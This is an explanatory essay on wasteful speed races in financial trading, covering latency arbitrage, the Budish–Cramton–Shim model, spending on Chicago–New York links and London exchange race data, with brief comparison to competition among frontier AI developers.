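# Wasteful speed races in financial trading and what they imply for competition among AI developers

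## What is a speed race, and when is it wasteful?

A speed race is a contest in which the reward depends on arriving before rivals, so each contestant pays to be faster. Patent systems and fisheries with a short open season create such contests. Economists have measured speed races most closely on financial exchanges, where trading firms pay for straighter cables, microwave links and servers beside the exchange's own so that they can react to public news a fraction of a second before their competitors. People also use the word "race" for the competition among the companies that build the most capable AI models. Trading offers a long record of what a speed race costs, who gains from it and what happens when somebody tries to stop it.

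### How an exchange decides who is first

Most stock and futures exchanges run a continuous limit order book. A trader sends an order that names a price and a quantity, for example an offer to sell 100 shares at $10.01. If nobody is willing to buy at that price yet, the order waits in the book as a standing offer. When a matching order arrives, the exchange's computer (the matching engine) immediately executes the trade. It processes orders one at a time, in the sequence they arrive, and if two standing offers have the same price, the earlier one trades first.

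A liquidity provider is a trader who posts standing offers for others to accept, such as an offer to buy at $10.00 and another to sell at $10.01. The one-cent gap is the bid-ask spread, and an investor who bought and then immediately sold would lose one cent per share. The investor pays the spread to trade at once, and it compensates the liquidity provider for standing ready. Specialists on the exchange floor used to do much of this work, with special privileges and corresponding obligations. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a consultation by the US stock-market regulator, firms trading with their own money had largely replaced them by then, generally without those privileges or obligations.

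Latency is the time between an event and the arrival of a trader's response at the exchange. In that time, market data travels from the exchange to the firm, the firm's computers decide what to do, and the order travels back. Firms can shorten both journeys through colocation, which means renting rack space in the exchange's own data centre and placing their servers a few metres from the matching engine. The SEC observed that speed matters to these firms both in absolute terms, as very small delays, and in relative terms, as being ahead of competitors "even if only by a microsecond". The importance of relative speed makes the contest a race, because a liquidity provider whose price is out of date must cancel it before another trader accepts it, and no fixed speed is enough if other traders keep getting faster.

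Computers intensify speed races because their speed is so consistent that even a tiny lead takes the whole prize. *Races, Rushes, and Runs* (Mannix, 2013) points out that a person who is 5 percent faster than a rival on average might win 60 races out of 100, whereas a computer that is 5 percent faster wins every time.

### What AI developers compete for

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), compete for customers, investment, advanced chips and a small pool of researchers. Their prize is harder to define than a trader's. A trading firm that reaches a mispriced share second gets nothing, while a lab that releases a model two months after a rival still has a product to sell. But some people in the field expect a lead in AI to grow as AI systems do more of the research, which would make being first worth far more than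 a few months of extra sales. How well the labs fit the pattern of a speed race depends largely on which description is closer to the truth.

### Private gain and social gain

Being first benefits the winner, but whether it benefits anyone else depends on what the head start changes. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) is the classic treatment, and its distinction between foreknowledge and discovery still organises the subject. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something everyone will eventually learn, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding out something that would stay hidden unless somebody looked for it, such as the properties of a new alloy.

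His example of foreknowledge uses a community of identical people who own claims to next year's corn. Each will receive 200 units in a good year, which has a probability of 60 percent, and 80 units in a bad one. They can trade these claims today, at 0.3 for each good-year unit and 0.5 for each bad-year unit. If one person secretly learns that the year will be good, that person can sell the 80 bad-year claims for 40, use the 40 to buy 133 more good-year claims, and end up with 333 units of corn instead of 200. If everybody learns the same fact at the same moment, the price of bad-year claims drops to zero, nobody can sell them, and each person ends the year with the 200 units they would have had anyway. The news is worth a great deal to one person who learns it secretly but nothing to the community, because the secret buyer's extra corn comes out of other people's share, so any real resources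 used to get such news early are a loss.

Hirshleifer then allowed people to produce as well as trade. Public news now has value, because people can invest to suit the coming year. Secret news still does not help, because claims to bad-year corn still sell at the old price, and so the informed person keeps investing in that corn even when he knows it will never be harvested. But a speculator who has taken a position gains by spreading the news, and production adjusts once prices move. So when people can produce, they may or may not spend too much on information. Before Hirshleifer, economists mostly presumed that people spent too little, because inventors capture only part of the benefit of their inventions. His argument removed that presumption but did not show that people generally spend too much.

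The public news that fast traders race to exploit is close to pure foreknowledge, because when a futures price moves in Chicago, everyone in New York who cares will know within milliseconds. Mannix thought that paying to get such news within a microsecond helps no one when the whole market gets it free a millisecond later. He defined racing as wasteful spending in a contest to trade ahead of others, and illustrated it with a story that a helicopter pilot had told him. In 1972 a mining company sent a drilling crew to test a remote zinc claim in the Yukon. A share trader hired the pilot to hover over the rig and look at the colour of the rock coming up, and built a radio relay tower in the wilderness so that the pilot could report it. By Mannix's calculation the helicopter cost more per hour than the drilling. The share price may have adjusted a few days sooner, but the company could not begin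 a road until the following summer or a mine until the summer after that, so the early news could not improve anything it did.

This is a single second-hand anecdote, and Mannix could only assume that the trade made money, but it shows how a trade can be both profitable and useless. Mannix accepted that markets could not function without news traders, and he saw merit in the view that their profits pay for more accurate prices. But he argued that as the time advantage shrinks, the benefit of earlier prices falls towards zero, while each further microsecond costs more to gain than the last. The forum post *Failure of convergence to social optimum in high frequency trading* gives a stylised example. If businesses look at market prices once a minute, traders who bring prices into line within that minute add to output, but competing to do it within ten microseconds adds only cost.

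When a prize exists whether or not anyone hurries, competitors tend to use up its value in trying to win it. Economists call such a prize a rent, meaning income that comes from position or from the rules rather than from producing something of value. In a fishery with a short season, crews buy bigger and faster boats that may be useful for only a couple of weeks a year, until the extra cost has absorbed what the fish were worth above the cost of catching them. Mannix stressed that this competition drives profits to zero, but not costs. Thin profits among the racers are therefore no evidence that the race costs little. He also noted that when managers restrict one kind of gear, crews spend more on gear that is still allowed.

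### Races for something worth having

In a patent race the prize is a new invention, which does have social value, and earlier is better. Waste can arise even so. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a number of identical firms that each choose how much to spend on research. Spending of x gives a firm a rate h(x) at which success may arrive at any moment, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. If somebody does succeed, the chance that it is a given firm is that firm's own rate divided by the sum of everyone's rates:

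chance of winning = h(x₁) / [h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ)]

When a firm spends more, it raises the top of this fraction for itself and the bottom for every rival. It gains from the first and has no reason to consider the harm to its rivals from the second, so each firm spends more than would be best for all of them together.

Loury found a second source of waste in entry. If research becomes productive only after some minimum outlay, new firms keep joining until expected profits are gone, and by then too many are duplicating each other's work. Each firm spends less as rivals multiply, yet the first success is still expected sooner because more firms are trying. But the time saved is worth less to society than the extra spending. That conclusion assumes that the winner's prize equals the invention's value to society. If other people benefit a good deal more than the winner does, the extra spending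 may not be excessive.

*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) reached a similar result about pace. Competition in research can push innovation past the socially best level, and the market may settle on "excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking". Risk here means betting on research approaches that may fail, not danger to the public, which neither model includes.

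Most ordinary competition also takes something from rivals. Economists call this part of a firm's gain business stealing, and it is harmless as long as customers gain what the rivals lose. The economist Steve Landsburg contrasted this with a speed race in *High Frequency Rentseeking*, a post on the blog The Big Questions about a $300 million cable that Spread Networks had built to save traders three milliseconds. A new orange grove slightly lowers the value of existing groves, but buyers of oranges gain exactly what the other growers lose. A slightly faster cable can destroy most of the value of the older one while giving the public almost nothing. To put an upper limit on the public benefit, Landsburg imagined the entire US economy standing idle until a single trade went through. Even then, completing the trade three milliseconds sooner would add only about $1,500 of output.

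That figure is for one trade, while the $300 million is for a cable that carries a great many, so the two are not directly comparable, as several readers objected. Landsburg answered that the right comparison is between public and private value per trade, which is fair, but he did not calculate the private value. A stronger objection is that speed may let liquidity providers work at lower risk and quote narrower spreads, which would lower the cost of trading and perhaps of raising capital. Counting the seconds saved leaves out this benefit, and only data on spreads can show whether it exists.

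The economist Don Boudreaux asked whether, by the same reasoning, Amazon was a waste, since it had ruined bookshops. Landsburg replied that some of that competition had brought customers huge improvements, but that competition to become the sole supplier of a product that costs almost nothing to copy could go badly wrong. He said somebody would invest half a trillion dollars to redirect a trillion dollars of profit, even if consumers gained only ten cents. He knew of no general theory that separates the good cases from the bad ones, and concluded that each has to be judged on its own numbers.

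### A worked example

In a hypothetical race, two firms compete for a fixed prize of 100, and each can pay 40 to be faster. If only one firm pays, it takes the whole prize. Otherwise, they split it.

| | Firm B does not pay | Firm B pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A does not pay** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **Firm A pays 40** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Firm A earns more by paying for speed whether or not firm B pays. It gets 60 instead of 50 if B doesn't pay, and 10 instead of 0 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both pay. They end up with 10 each instead of 50 each, having spent 80 in total on speed that gave neither an advantage. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that stops paying on its own drops from 10 to 0, but a limit that bound both firms would make both better off. Raising the price of speed doesn't end the race while the price is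 below 50. At 49, both firms would still pay, and they would spend 98 of the 100 on speed and keep 1 each.

Suppose the same 80 of spending also produces something that customers value at 100, such as cheaper trading or a better product. The race is then worth having, because society is 20 better off after costs than if neither firm had paid. The firms' own payoffs are the same as before, and they would race either way.

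Finally, suppose that the spending brings customers their 100 but also creates a 5 percent chance that outsiders, people who are neither the firms nor their customers, lose 2,000. The expected loss is 100, which turns the gain of 20 into a loss of 80. The payoffs in the table don't change for the two firms, so they still race.

The same calculation applies to any speed race, in trading or in AI. It subtracts what the contestants spend to win the prize from each other, adds what customers gain from the speed, and subtracts the expected harm to everyone else. Trading data mostly help estimate the first two amounts. In AI, the third may be the largest, and it is also the hardest to estimate. In the invented example, the race breaks even if the chance of disaster is 1 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, society loses 80 even though customers gain 100, which is the same loss as when the race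 only decides who wins the prize.

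## Why does continuous trading make firms race for speed?

When public news changes what a share is worth, every standing offer to trade it is at the wrong price until the trader who posted it can withdraw it. Anyone whose order reaches the exchange before then can still trade at the old price. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued that firms race for speed to profit from these opportunities, and that the opportunities exist because exchanges run continuously and process orders one at a time. They modeled how the profits arise and who pays for them, and used seven years of price data to test whether competition had eroded them.

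### How a jump in price starts a race

In the model, people trade one security, and a public signal shows everyone its true value. The security could be a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and the signal could be the price of a futures contract on that index. Investors arrive at random, each wanting to buy or sell one unit immediately, and have no private information. Trading firms are always present and try to buy below the true value and sell above it.

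Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, a conference talk on this research, described the model as a deliberate "best case" for liquidity. The firms don't mind risk, nobody has private information, and anyone who holds the security can convert it to cash at its true value at no cost. The model therefore has neither the inventory costs nor the danger of trading with somebody better informed that earlier theories used to explain the bid-ask spread. One would expect competing firms to buy and sell at exactly the true value, with no spread.

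Continuous trading makes firms race for speed because an asset's true value sometimes jumps while old offers are still open. Suppose the value is 100 pence, and one firm, acting as the liquidity provider, offers to sell at 101 pence. If the value then jumps to 110, other firms race to buy at 101 before the provider can cancel its offer.

1. All the trading firms see the new value at the same moment.
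2. The provider sends the exchange a message to cancel the offer at 101 pence, so that it can post a new one at 111.
3. Every other trading firm sends an order to buy at 101 pence.
4. The exchange processes these messages one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, the provider loses nothing. If any other message comes first, its sender pays 101 pence for something worth 110, and the provider loses 9 pence.

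Sniping (step 3) means trading against a standing offer after public news has made its price outdated but before its owner can cancel it. Latency arbitrage is the profit from reacting first to information that everyone can see.

If N firms are equally fast, their messages arrive together and the exchange handles them in random order. The provider sends one of the N messages, so the provider loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N, which is half the time against one sniper and nine times in ten against nine. Faster equipment doesn't improve the provider's odds if the snipers buy it too.

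Random order is close to what happens on a real exchange. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large British companies over nine weeks in 2015. In about 4 percent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly later than the message it beat, because of small irregularities in the exchange's computers.

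In Hirshleifer's corn example, nobody profited from news that everyone learned at the same time, because the old prices disappeared immediately. On a continuous exchange, the old price stays available until a message removes it, so someone profits even from news that everyone received at the same instant. An early draft, *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013), called this the logical extreme of Hirshleifer's foreknowledge.

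### Who pays for the prize

Liquidity providers know that snipers will sometimes catch them, and they set their spread to cover the loss. To work out how wide it must be, let L be what a provider would lose to snipers over a day if it lost every race. With N equally fast firms, of which one provides liquidity and the rest snipe, daily incomes before any spending on speed are:

provider's income = (investor trades × half the spread) − L × (N − 1)/N

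each sniper's income = L × 1/N

The provider earns half the spread on each investor's trade, because the investor buys that much above the true value or sells that much below it. Any firm can switch roles. If providing liquidity paid better, a sniper would undercut the provider by offering a slightly narrower spread, and if sniping paid better, the provider would stop posting offers and join the snipers. So the two incomes must be equal. The fractions (N − 1)/N and 1/N add up to one, N drops out, and what remains is the model's condition for the spread:

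λ(invest) × s/2 = λ(jump) × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2)

λ(invest) and λ(jump) are how often investors arrive and how often the value jumps, s is the spread, and J is the size of a jump. Pr is the probability that a jump is bigger than half the spread, since sniping a smaller one earns no profit. E is the average amount by which those bigger jumps exceed half the spread. The left side is what investors pay the provider, and the right side is L. As the spread widens, the left side rises and the right side falls, so the two sides are equal at only one spread.

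In an invented example, 900 investors each trade one share on a typical day, and the share's value jumps by 10 pence 100 times. The provider offers one share at a time. If half the spread is 1 penny, investors pay £9 in total. Each jump gives a successful sniper 9 pence, so 100 jumps are also worth £9. If half the spread were 2 pence, investors would pay £18 and the jumps would be worth only £8 to snipers, so other firms would undercut the provider. If it were half a penny, investors would pay £4.50 and the jumps would be worth £9.50, so nobody would want to provide liquidity.

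The condition does not depend on the number of firms. Two firms or two hundred would charge the same 1 penny, even though they compete fiercely, because each is also a potential sniper. Ordinary price competition therefore cannot remove the cost.

Larger trades cost investors more per share. A provider who offers two shares can lose both to a sniper at every jump, but not every investor wants two. If only 300 of the 900 do, the provider must charge a half-spread of 2.5 pence on the second share to break even, since the 300 × 2.5 pence earned from investors equals the 100 × 7.5 pence lost to snipers. Budish and colleagues concluded in the draft that sniping makes markets thin as well as costly. They argued that spreads are wider than they need to be, not that they are wider than before electronic trading.

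### What happens when speed costs money

So far the firms have been equally fast for free. Now suppose a firm must pay an amount c each day to be fast, and any firm may do so. Fast firms share the prize equally on average, so more will enter as long as each one's share exceeds c. Entry stops when the total that investors pay equals the total that firms spend:

λ(invest) × s/2 = N × c

In the example, speed costs each firm £1.50 per day. The half-spread stays at 1 penny because a slow firm that provided liquidity and lost every race would break even at that spread.

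| Fast firms | Chance that a fast provider loses the race | Income per fast firm | Left after paying for speed | Total spent on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | £9.00 | £7.50 | £1.50 |
| 2 | 1/2 | £4.50 | £3.00 | £3.00 |
| 3 | 2/3 | £3.00 | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| 4 | 3/4 | £2.25 | £0.75 | £6.00 |
| 5 | 4/5 | £1.80 | £0.30 | £7.50 |
| 6 | 5/6 | £1.50 | £0 | £9.00 |

Six firms enter, each spends £1.50 to earn £1.50, and the whole £9 goes on speed. If a new technology cut the price of speed to £0.90, ten firms would enter and again spend £9 between them. Cheaper speed therefore attracts more racers without lowering the bill. (The match is exact only when the price divides evenly into the prize. At £2, four firms would enter, spend £8 and keep £1.)

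Budish summed up the two conditions in one line that sets the prize in the race, the spending on speed and the cost to investors equal to each other. The firms pay for the equipment with money they get from investors through the spread, and each investor in the example pays a penny.

The prize grows with the size of price jumps. If every jump were 20 pence instead of 10, the half-spread would settle at 2 pence and the prize would double to £18. With speed still costing £1.50 per firm, twelve firms would race instead of six.

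### The prisoner's dilemma in trading speed

The six firms are in the same prisoner's dilemma as firms A and B in the earlier example. If none of them bought speed, each would win as many races as before and keep its £1.50 a day. But if only one firm bought speed, it would win every race and keep £7.50 a day, while the others would earn nothing.

Liquidity providers need speed as much as snipers do, because they must cancel their offers before snipers can trade on them. When Spread Networks opened its cable between New York and Chicago in 2010, one observer quoted in the 2013 draft said that "anybody pinging both markets has to be on this line, or they're dead." In *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, a summary of the research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Romero (2015) reported that exchanges carefully measure the cables of firms renting space beside the exchanges' servers, so that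 no firm's cable is a few feet shorter than another's.

An agreement to stay slow would have to bind outsiders as well as the six firms, since a seventh could buy speed and take the entire £9. It also wouldn't help investors. The spread doesn't depend on the cost of speed, so investors would still pay £9 a day, and the firms would keep the money instead of spending it. In the model, firms spend on speed because of sniping, and the sniping would continue if the spending stopped. Budish and colleagues therefore proposed changing how exchanges process orders, by collecting them for perhaps a tenth of a second and clearing them together at one price.

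### What the S&P 500 data showed

If the prize comes from the way exchanges work, as it does in the model, competition should make firms faster without making the prize smaller. Budish and colleagues tested this with a futures contract (ticker ES) that trades in Chicago and an exchange-traded fund (ticker SPY) that trades in New York. Both follow the S&P 500 index and are among the most heavily traded securities in the world. The data came from the exchanges' own feeds, with millisecond timestamps, and covered January 2005 to December 2011.

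Over a day, an hour or even a minute, the two prices move together almost perfectly, but over a few milliseconds they are almost unrelated. According to the 2013 draft, the median correlation between their returns in 2011 was about 0.09 over 10 milliseconds and 0.007 over 1 millisecond, where 1 would mean that they moved in step and 0 that they were unrelated. Part of the reason is that light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between Chicago and New York. But the correlation was still essentially zero however Budish and colleagues adjusted the clocks for the distance. Each security has its own order book, and nothing in the exchanges' design moves both prices at once, so somebody has to see the change in one market and send a message to the other.

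The draft gives an example from 9 August 2011. Just before 1:52 in the afternoon, Chicago time, the futures price jumped by about 2.5 index points before the price of the fund moved. For a fraction of a second, a trader could buy the fund, sell the futures and lock in the difference. The economists counted an average of about a thousand such opportunities a day, worth around $75 million a year in total, or roughly $300 each.

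These opportunities became much shorter over the seven years, but they did not become less profitable:

| | 2005 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Median life of an opportunity | 97 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds |
| Median profit per unit traded | about 0.08 index points | about 0.08 index points |

The index was at about 1,120 that afternoon, so 0.08 points was less than one basis point (one hundredth of one percent). The number of opportunities varied a great deal from year to year, almost entirely with market volatility. This fits the model, in which more and bigger price jumps mean a bigger prize. Prices also came back into line faster over the years, but in every year the correlation was close to zero at short enough intervals.

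The estimate of $75 million a year covers one pair of securities. A firm that captured all of it would have recovered the $300 million cost of the Spread Networks cable in four years, before running costs. In his talk, Budish listed dozens of other pairs that offer the same kind of trade, including gold futures and gold funds, Treasury bonds of neighbouring maturities, and currency futures and the currencies themselves. An even simpler case is a single company's stock, which trades on many American exchanges at once, so a price change on one makes offers on all the others out of date.

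### Why competition did not shrink the prize

When several traders notice that something is too cheap, they normally bid against each other until the price rises and little profit is left. Snipers cannot bid up an out-of-date offer, because it trades at its posted price with whoever arrives first. A rival can win only by arriving sooner. Competition therefore shortens the life of each opportunity and uses up the racers' profits by making them spend more on speed, but it does not reduce the 9 pence available to the winner.

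Neither of the model's two conditions depends on how fast the firms are. If all six firms in the example replaced their cables with microwave links, each would still win one race in six. Something close to this happened between New York and Chicago. The Spread Networks cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and by 2013 microwave links had cut it to 8.5, making the expensive cable obsolete. Light needs about 8 milliseconds for the round trip, so little remained to be gained there, but firms moved on to trading algorithms built into hardware, and to space next to exchanges and even on the exchanges' roofs. In the London data from 2015, the winner most often beat the next message by only 5 to 10 microseconds, or millionths of a second.

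The prize survives because values move in jumps. If a 10-pence move came as a hundred steps of a tenth of a penny, and the provider had time to update its offer after each one, no step would exceed the half-spread of 1 penny and snipers would have nothing to take. Faster providers could then keep their prices closer to the true value, so speed would shrink the prize. The steady 0.08 points is good evidence that this did not happen with the two S&P 500 securities, but those data end in 2011. Aquilina and colleagues also pointed out that it is unclear how to extrapolate from one trade to the whole market. They instead measured the races on an entire exchange, and estimated that such races are worth on the order of $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

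The model also depends on news that everyone sees. Some jumps come from private information, such as a trader's own research, and a provider who hasn't seen the news cannot race to cancel. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) extends the model to include traders with private information alongside the public jumps. In the £9 example, adding 50 private jumps a day to the 100 public ones would raise the half-spread to about 1.43 pence. Investors would pay £12.86, of which £8.57 would go to the racers and £4.29 to the informed traders. If all 100 of the original jumps had been private, the half-spread would still have been 1 penny, but there would have been no race to react to public news. Because the spread alone doesn't show how much of it comes from racing, estimates of the prize need data on the races themselves.

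In the model, spending equals the prize because firms can enter freely, an assumption that is harder to defend. In the London data, six firms won 82 percent of races and also lost 87 percent of them. That doesn't prove that outsiders are shut out, because free entry in the example also ends with six firms. But Aquilina and colleagues cited Swedish data in which relatively faster firms earned significantly higher profits, whereas in the basic model every fast firm earns the same. In the London races, the top six firms took about 80 percent of the offers that were taken but provided only 42 percent of them, so much of the prize came from firms outside the group. This is consistent with the model, in which slow firms break even as liquidity providers at the same spread that leaves fast firms indifferent between providing and sniping.

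If something does keep new racers out, investors pay the same but the firms keep more of the money. With entry limited to three firms, the investors in the example still pay £9, but the firms spend £4.50 on speed and keep £4.50. Some of the spending on speed goes to the exchange as fees for a place near its servers or a faster data feed. Any part of those fees above the cost of providing the service isn't waste, because it moves money from trading firms to the exchange without using up labour or equipment. The race therefore costs investors £9 and wastes at most that much.

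## How much do traders spend on speed, and how much is there to win?

The best records of spending on speed come from a single route of about 1,180 kilometres. It connects Aurora, outside Chicago, where S&P 500 futures trade, to the New Jersey data centres that trade the fund tracking the same index. The futures price usually moves first, so firms compete to get price changes to New Jersey fastest.

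### Cable and microwave between Chicago and New York

Before 2010, as Budish and colleagues describe, the cables between Chicago and New York zigzagged along railway tracks and around mountains. Spread Networks laid its $300 million cable in a nearly straight line, which took 3 milliseconds off the round trip. According to WatersTechnology's *Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link*, a Spread Networks executive said that light would need about 12.5 milliseconds even in a fibre with no slack. The cable was therefore already close to the fastest speed possible with glass fibre.

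Glass slows light to about 70 percent of its speed in air. A microwave network sends the signal through air instead, relaying it from tower to tower. Each tower needs a clear line of sight to the next, and because the Earth curves, a hop over flat ground can't be much longer than 70 kilometres. Getting from Chicago to New Jersey takes at least about 20 hops. Each radio adds a small delay, and bends in the route add distance.

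Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, used public data to trace the change. On 558 days between April 2010 and August 2012, they measured how soon traders in New Jersey reacted to trades that moved the futures price in Chicago. The earliest reactions came after 6 to 7 milliseconds in autumn 2010 and after 3 to 4 by August 2012. Some came sooner than light could have travelled from Chicago to New Jersey, so either traders had begun to predict the Chicago price or they were sending orders to both places at a prearranged moment.

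Anyone in the US who runs a microwave link on licensed frequencies must file its details with the Federal Communications Commission, and the filings are public. Laughlin and colleagues joined the links in these filings into routes and found 15 complete networks, most of them registered to companies that kept the real user's name off the licence.

| Route | One way (milliseconds) | Round trip (milliseconds) |
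|---|---|---|
| Fastest cable before August 2010 | 7.25–7.95 | 14.5–15.9 |
| Spread Networks cable | 6.65 | 13.3 |
| The 15 microwave networks, 2012 | 4.2–5.2 | 8.4–10.4 |
| Best microwave network they expected | 4.03 | 8.1 |
| Light in a straight line | 3.93 | 7.9 |

The researchers estimated the cost of the 15 networks from their 554 hops, each of which cost between $100,000 and $250,000 to build. They used the upper figure because traders wanted customised equipment, which gives about $139 million. Space on a tower rents for about $100 a month per foot of antenna, or roughly $19,000 a year for a hop with two 8-foot antennas. Power, maintenance and other running costs bring that to about twice as much. Over five years, running the networks adds about $100 million, for a total of about $250 million. With the $300 million cable, spending on this one route comes to more than $500 million.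 Using the lower price per hop would reduce the estimate by about $80 million, while including the cable's running costs and several unfinished networks, which the researchers left out, would increase it.

The fastest networks were generally the cheapest, because each extra hop adds expense and delay. The route licensed to Jefferson Microwave had 20 hops and took an estimated 0.23 milliseconds longer than light. SW Networks' route had 77 hops and took 1.27 milliseconds longer. At $250,000 a hop, the two routes would have cost about $5 million and $19 million. Skill in choosing towers made most of the difference, and Laughlin and colleagues thought a newcomer could match or beat the best network for $5 million to $8 million. They expected further gains to become prohibitively expensive only once a network was within about a tenth of a millisecond of light's travel time.

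About 10,000 trades a day set off a reaction in New Jersey. By one calculation, those trades carry roughly one bit of information per second, not much more than Edison's stock ticker did. Any one of the 15 networks had more than enough capacity to deliver that information to every firm, so the other 14 mainly affected who received it first.

The cable lost value quickly. In 2017 the fibre company Zayo agreed to buy Spread Networks for $127 million, less than half of what the cable had reportedly cost to build. Investors were also paying for speed on other routes. Laughlin and colleagues cited press reports of a $300 million cable that would save about 6 milliseconds between New York and London, and a $430 million one that saved 3 milliseconds between Singapore and Tokyo. Undersea cables also carry ordinary traffic, so only part of their cost counts as spending on speed.

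### What exchanges earn from speed

Trading firms also pay the exchanges for colocation and for data feeds faster than the public one. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) estimated this income from company accounts in *Will the Market Fix the Market*, an early version of their theory of exchange competition. BATS, one of the three big American exchange groups, published the clearest figures. In 2015 its US share business earned $114 million from market data, $64 million from colocation and connections, and $81 million from trading fees after rebates. Its operating expenses were $110 million, so it would have lost $29 million without the data and connection fees.

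The economists estimate that the three groups together earned $675 million to $790 million from speed products in 2015, excluding income from the slower public feed. Assuming growth of about 9 percent a year, that would have reached about $1 billion in 2018. Ordinary trading fees, on roughly a trillion shares a year, brought in only about $200 million. The exchanges therefore have a strong reason to keep the race going.

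These figures are estimates, because neither Nasdaq nor the New York Stock Exchange reports its US share business separately. They may overstate how much traders pay to compete on speed, since a broker might buy a fast feed only to route customers' orders well.

A colocation fee is partly a charge for a scarce location. Angel (2014, *When Finance Meets Physics*) pointed out that if regulators banned colocation, firms would move to the nearest available building and its landlord would collect the rent instead. Angel was a director of the Direct Edge exchanges, which did not sell colocation directly but ran their systems in commercial data centres where traders could rent space nearby.

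### The race in nanoseconds

Firms now also compete over nanoseconds (billionths of a second) inside the exchange's network. At Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, the start of an electronic order can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds before its price and quantity. Eurex's network switches begin forwarding a message as soon as its first bytes arrive, so the message that starts first gets the better place in the queue. A firm can therefore start sending an order before it knows whether it wants to trade, and complete it only if the news turns out to be favourable.

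Traders call this speculative triggering. Eurex acknowledged in *Insights into trading system dynamics* that the network's design encouraged the practice and that firms were sending messages purely to reserve a place. In July 2020 the exchange introduced special addresses for messages that its system should discard.

By 2025 the practice had led to a public dispute. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reported that the trading firm Mosaic Finance accused rivals of sending millions of malformed fragments a second. Mosaic said these escaped Eurex's limit of 30,000 messages a second because they were not complete messages. According to Celent's *Déjà Queue*, Mosaic claimed that the trick gave its users a head start of 3.2 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about a metre, and had diverted €75 million to €100 million a year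 since 2022. Eurex denied the allegations, and the estimate of diverted money comes from a competitor that says it lost money.

Celent put the price of an order connection at €72,000 a year, so fifty would cost €3.6 million a year, which is small compared with the gain Mosaic alleged. If Mosaic was even roughly right, the firms spent most of that gain on something other than connections or kept it as profit.

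Global Trading's *The need for speed* analysed 2.3 billion orders in futures on the DAX, the German share index. The share that traders modified within a millisecond rose from 11 percent in 2019 to more than 17 percent in 2024. These figures show faster activity, but not how much traders spent on it. Aquilina and colleagues suggested that skilled people may be the most important investment. Salaries and chip designs don't appear in any public register, so a total for spending on the nanosecond race would need figures from the firms' own accounts.

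### How to find the losers of a race

The prize is easier to measure than the spending, if researchers can see the races. Standard exchange data show offers, cancellations and trades. Orders that arrive too late don't change the order book, so they don't appear in these data, and a researcher looking at a trade can't tell whether anyone else tried to make it.

Aquilina and colleagues identified the losers of each race from the exchange's replies to traders, which cover every message, including those that fail. Britain's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, used its legal powers to obtain the London data, which contain 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. A single clock on the outer edge of the exchange's network had stamped each message to within a microsecond, at the point where the trader could no longer speed it up.

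They counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

1. At least two traders sent messages about the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
2. At least one tried to trade against a standing offer, and the others tried either to trade against it or to cancel it.
3. At least one message succeeded and at least one failed.
4. The messages arrived at effectively the same time.

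The last condition needs a definition of "the same time". The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 microseconds to react to that report. A second message that arrived sooner than that could not have been a response to the first, so both traders were presumably reacting to the same earlier news. The cut-off varied with the exchange's processing time, averaged about 200 microseconds, and never exceeded 500.

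Suppose a liquidity provider is offering shares at 101 pence when news raises their value. A sniper's order arrives and buys them. The provider's cancellation arrives 7 microseconds later and fails, as does a second sniper's order that arrives 60 microseconds after the first. This counts as one race, which the first sniper won by 7 microseconds. An order that arrived 2 milliseconds after the first would not count as part of the race, because its sender could already have seen the trade.

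Messages could also bunch together by accident. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that if messages had arrived at random, a typical large company's shares would have had fewer than two such coincidences a day within 200 microseconds, but they found 537 races a day.

### What the races were worth

Those 537 races for the average company among Britain's 100 largest amount to about one a minute. The next 250 companies averaged 70 a day, and about a quarter of them had almost none. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, but half of all races had margins above 46. Races took up 0.043 seconds of a large company's trading day but included 22 percent of the value traded in its shares.

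To measure the prize, the economists compared the price in each race with the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices ten seconds later, and multiplied the difference by the number of shares. The average race for a large company's shares was worth about £2. Roughly one race in five showed a loss one second later, so sniping is not always profitable. Across all 350 companies, the prize came to about £132,000 a day.

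Dividing that by the value of all trading gives 0.42 basis points. In the theory, however, the burden falls on people who trade outside races, and it comes to 0.53 basis points of their trading, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Ordinary savers would hardly notice it, but a fund that traded £1 billion would pay about £53,000.

The effective spread, the gap between the price an investor gets and the midpoint at that moment, was just over 3 basis points. Removing 0.53 basis points from it would cut the cost of liquidity by about 17 percent, assuming competing liquidity providers passed on the whole saving, as they do in the model. Sniping accounted for about a sixth of the spread in London, whereas it accounts for all of it in the simplest version of the model.

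The messages also show that liquidity providers lost about 1.8 basis points on the trades they made in races and earned about 0.2 on their other trades. Speed gave them little protection, since the six firms that won most races still lost 1.7 basis points when someone else accepted their offers in a race, compared with 1.9 for everybody else. The six did try to cancel more often, in about 35 percent of the races that involved their offers, compared with about 8 percent for other firms. Trades in which one of the six took another's offer made up about 32 percent of the value traded in races.

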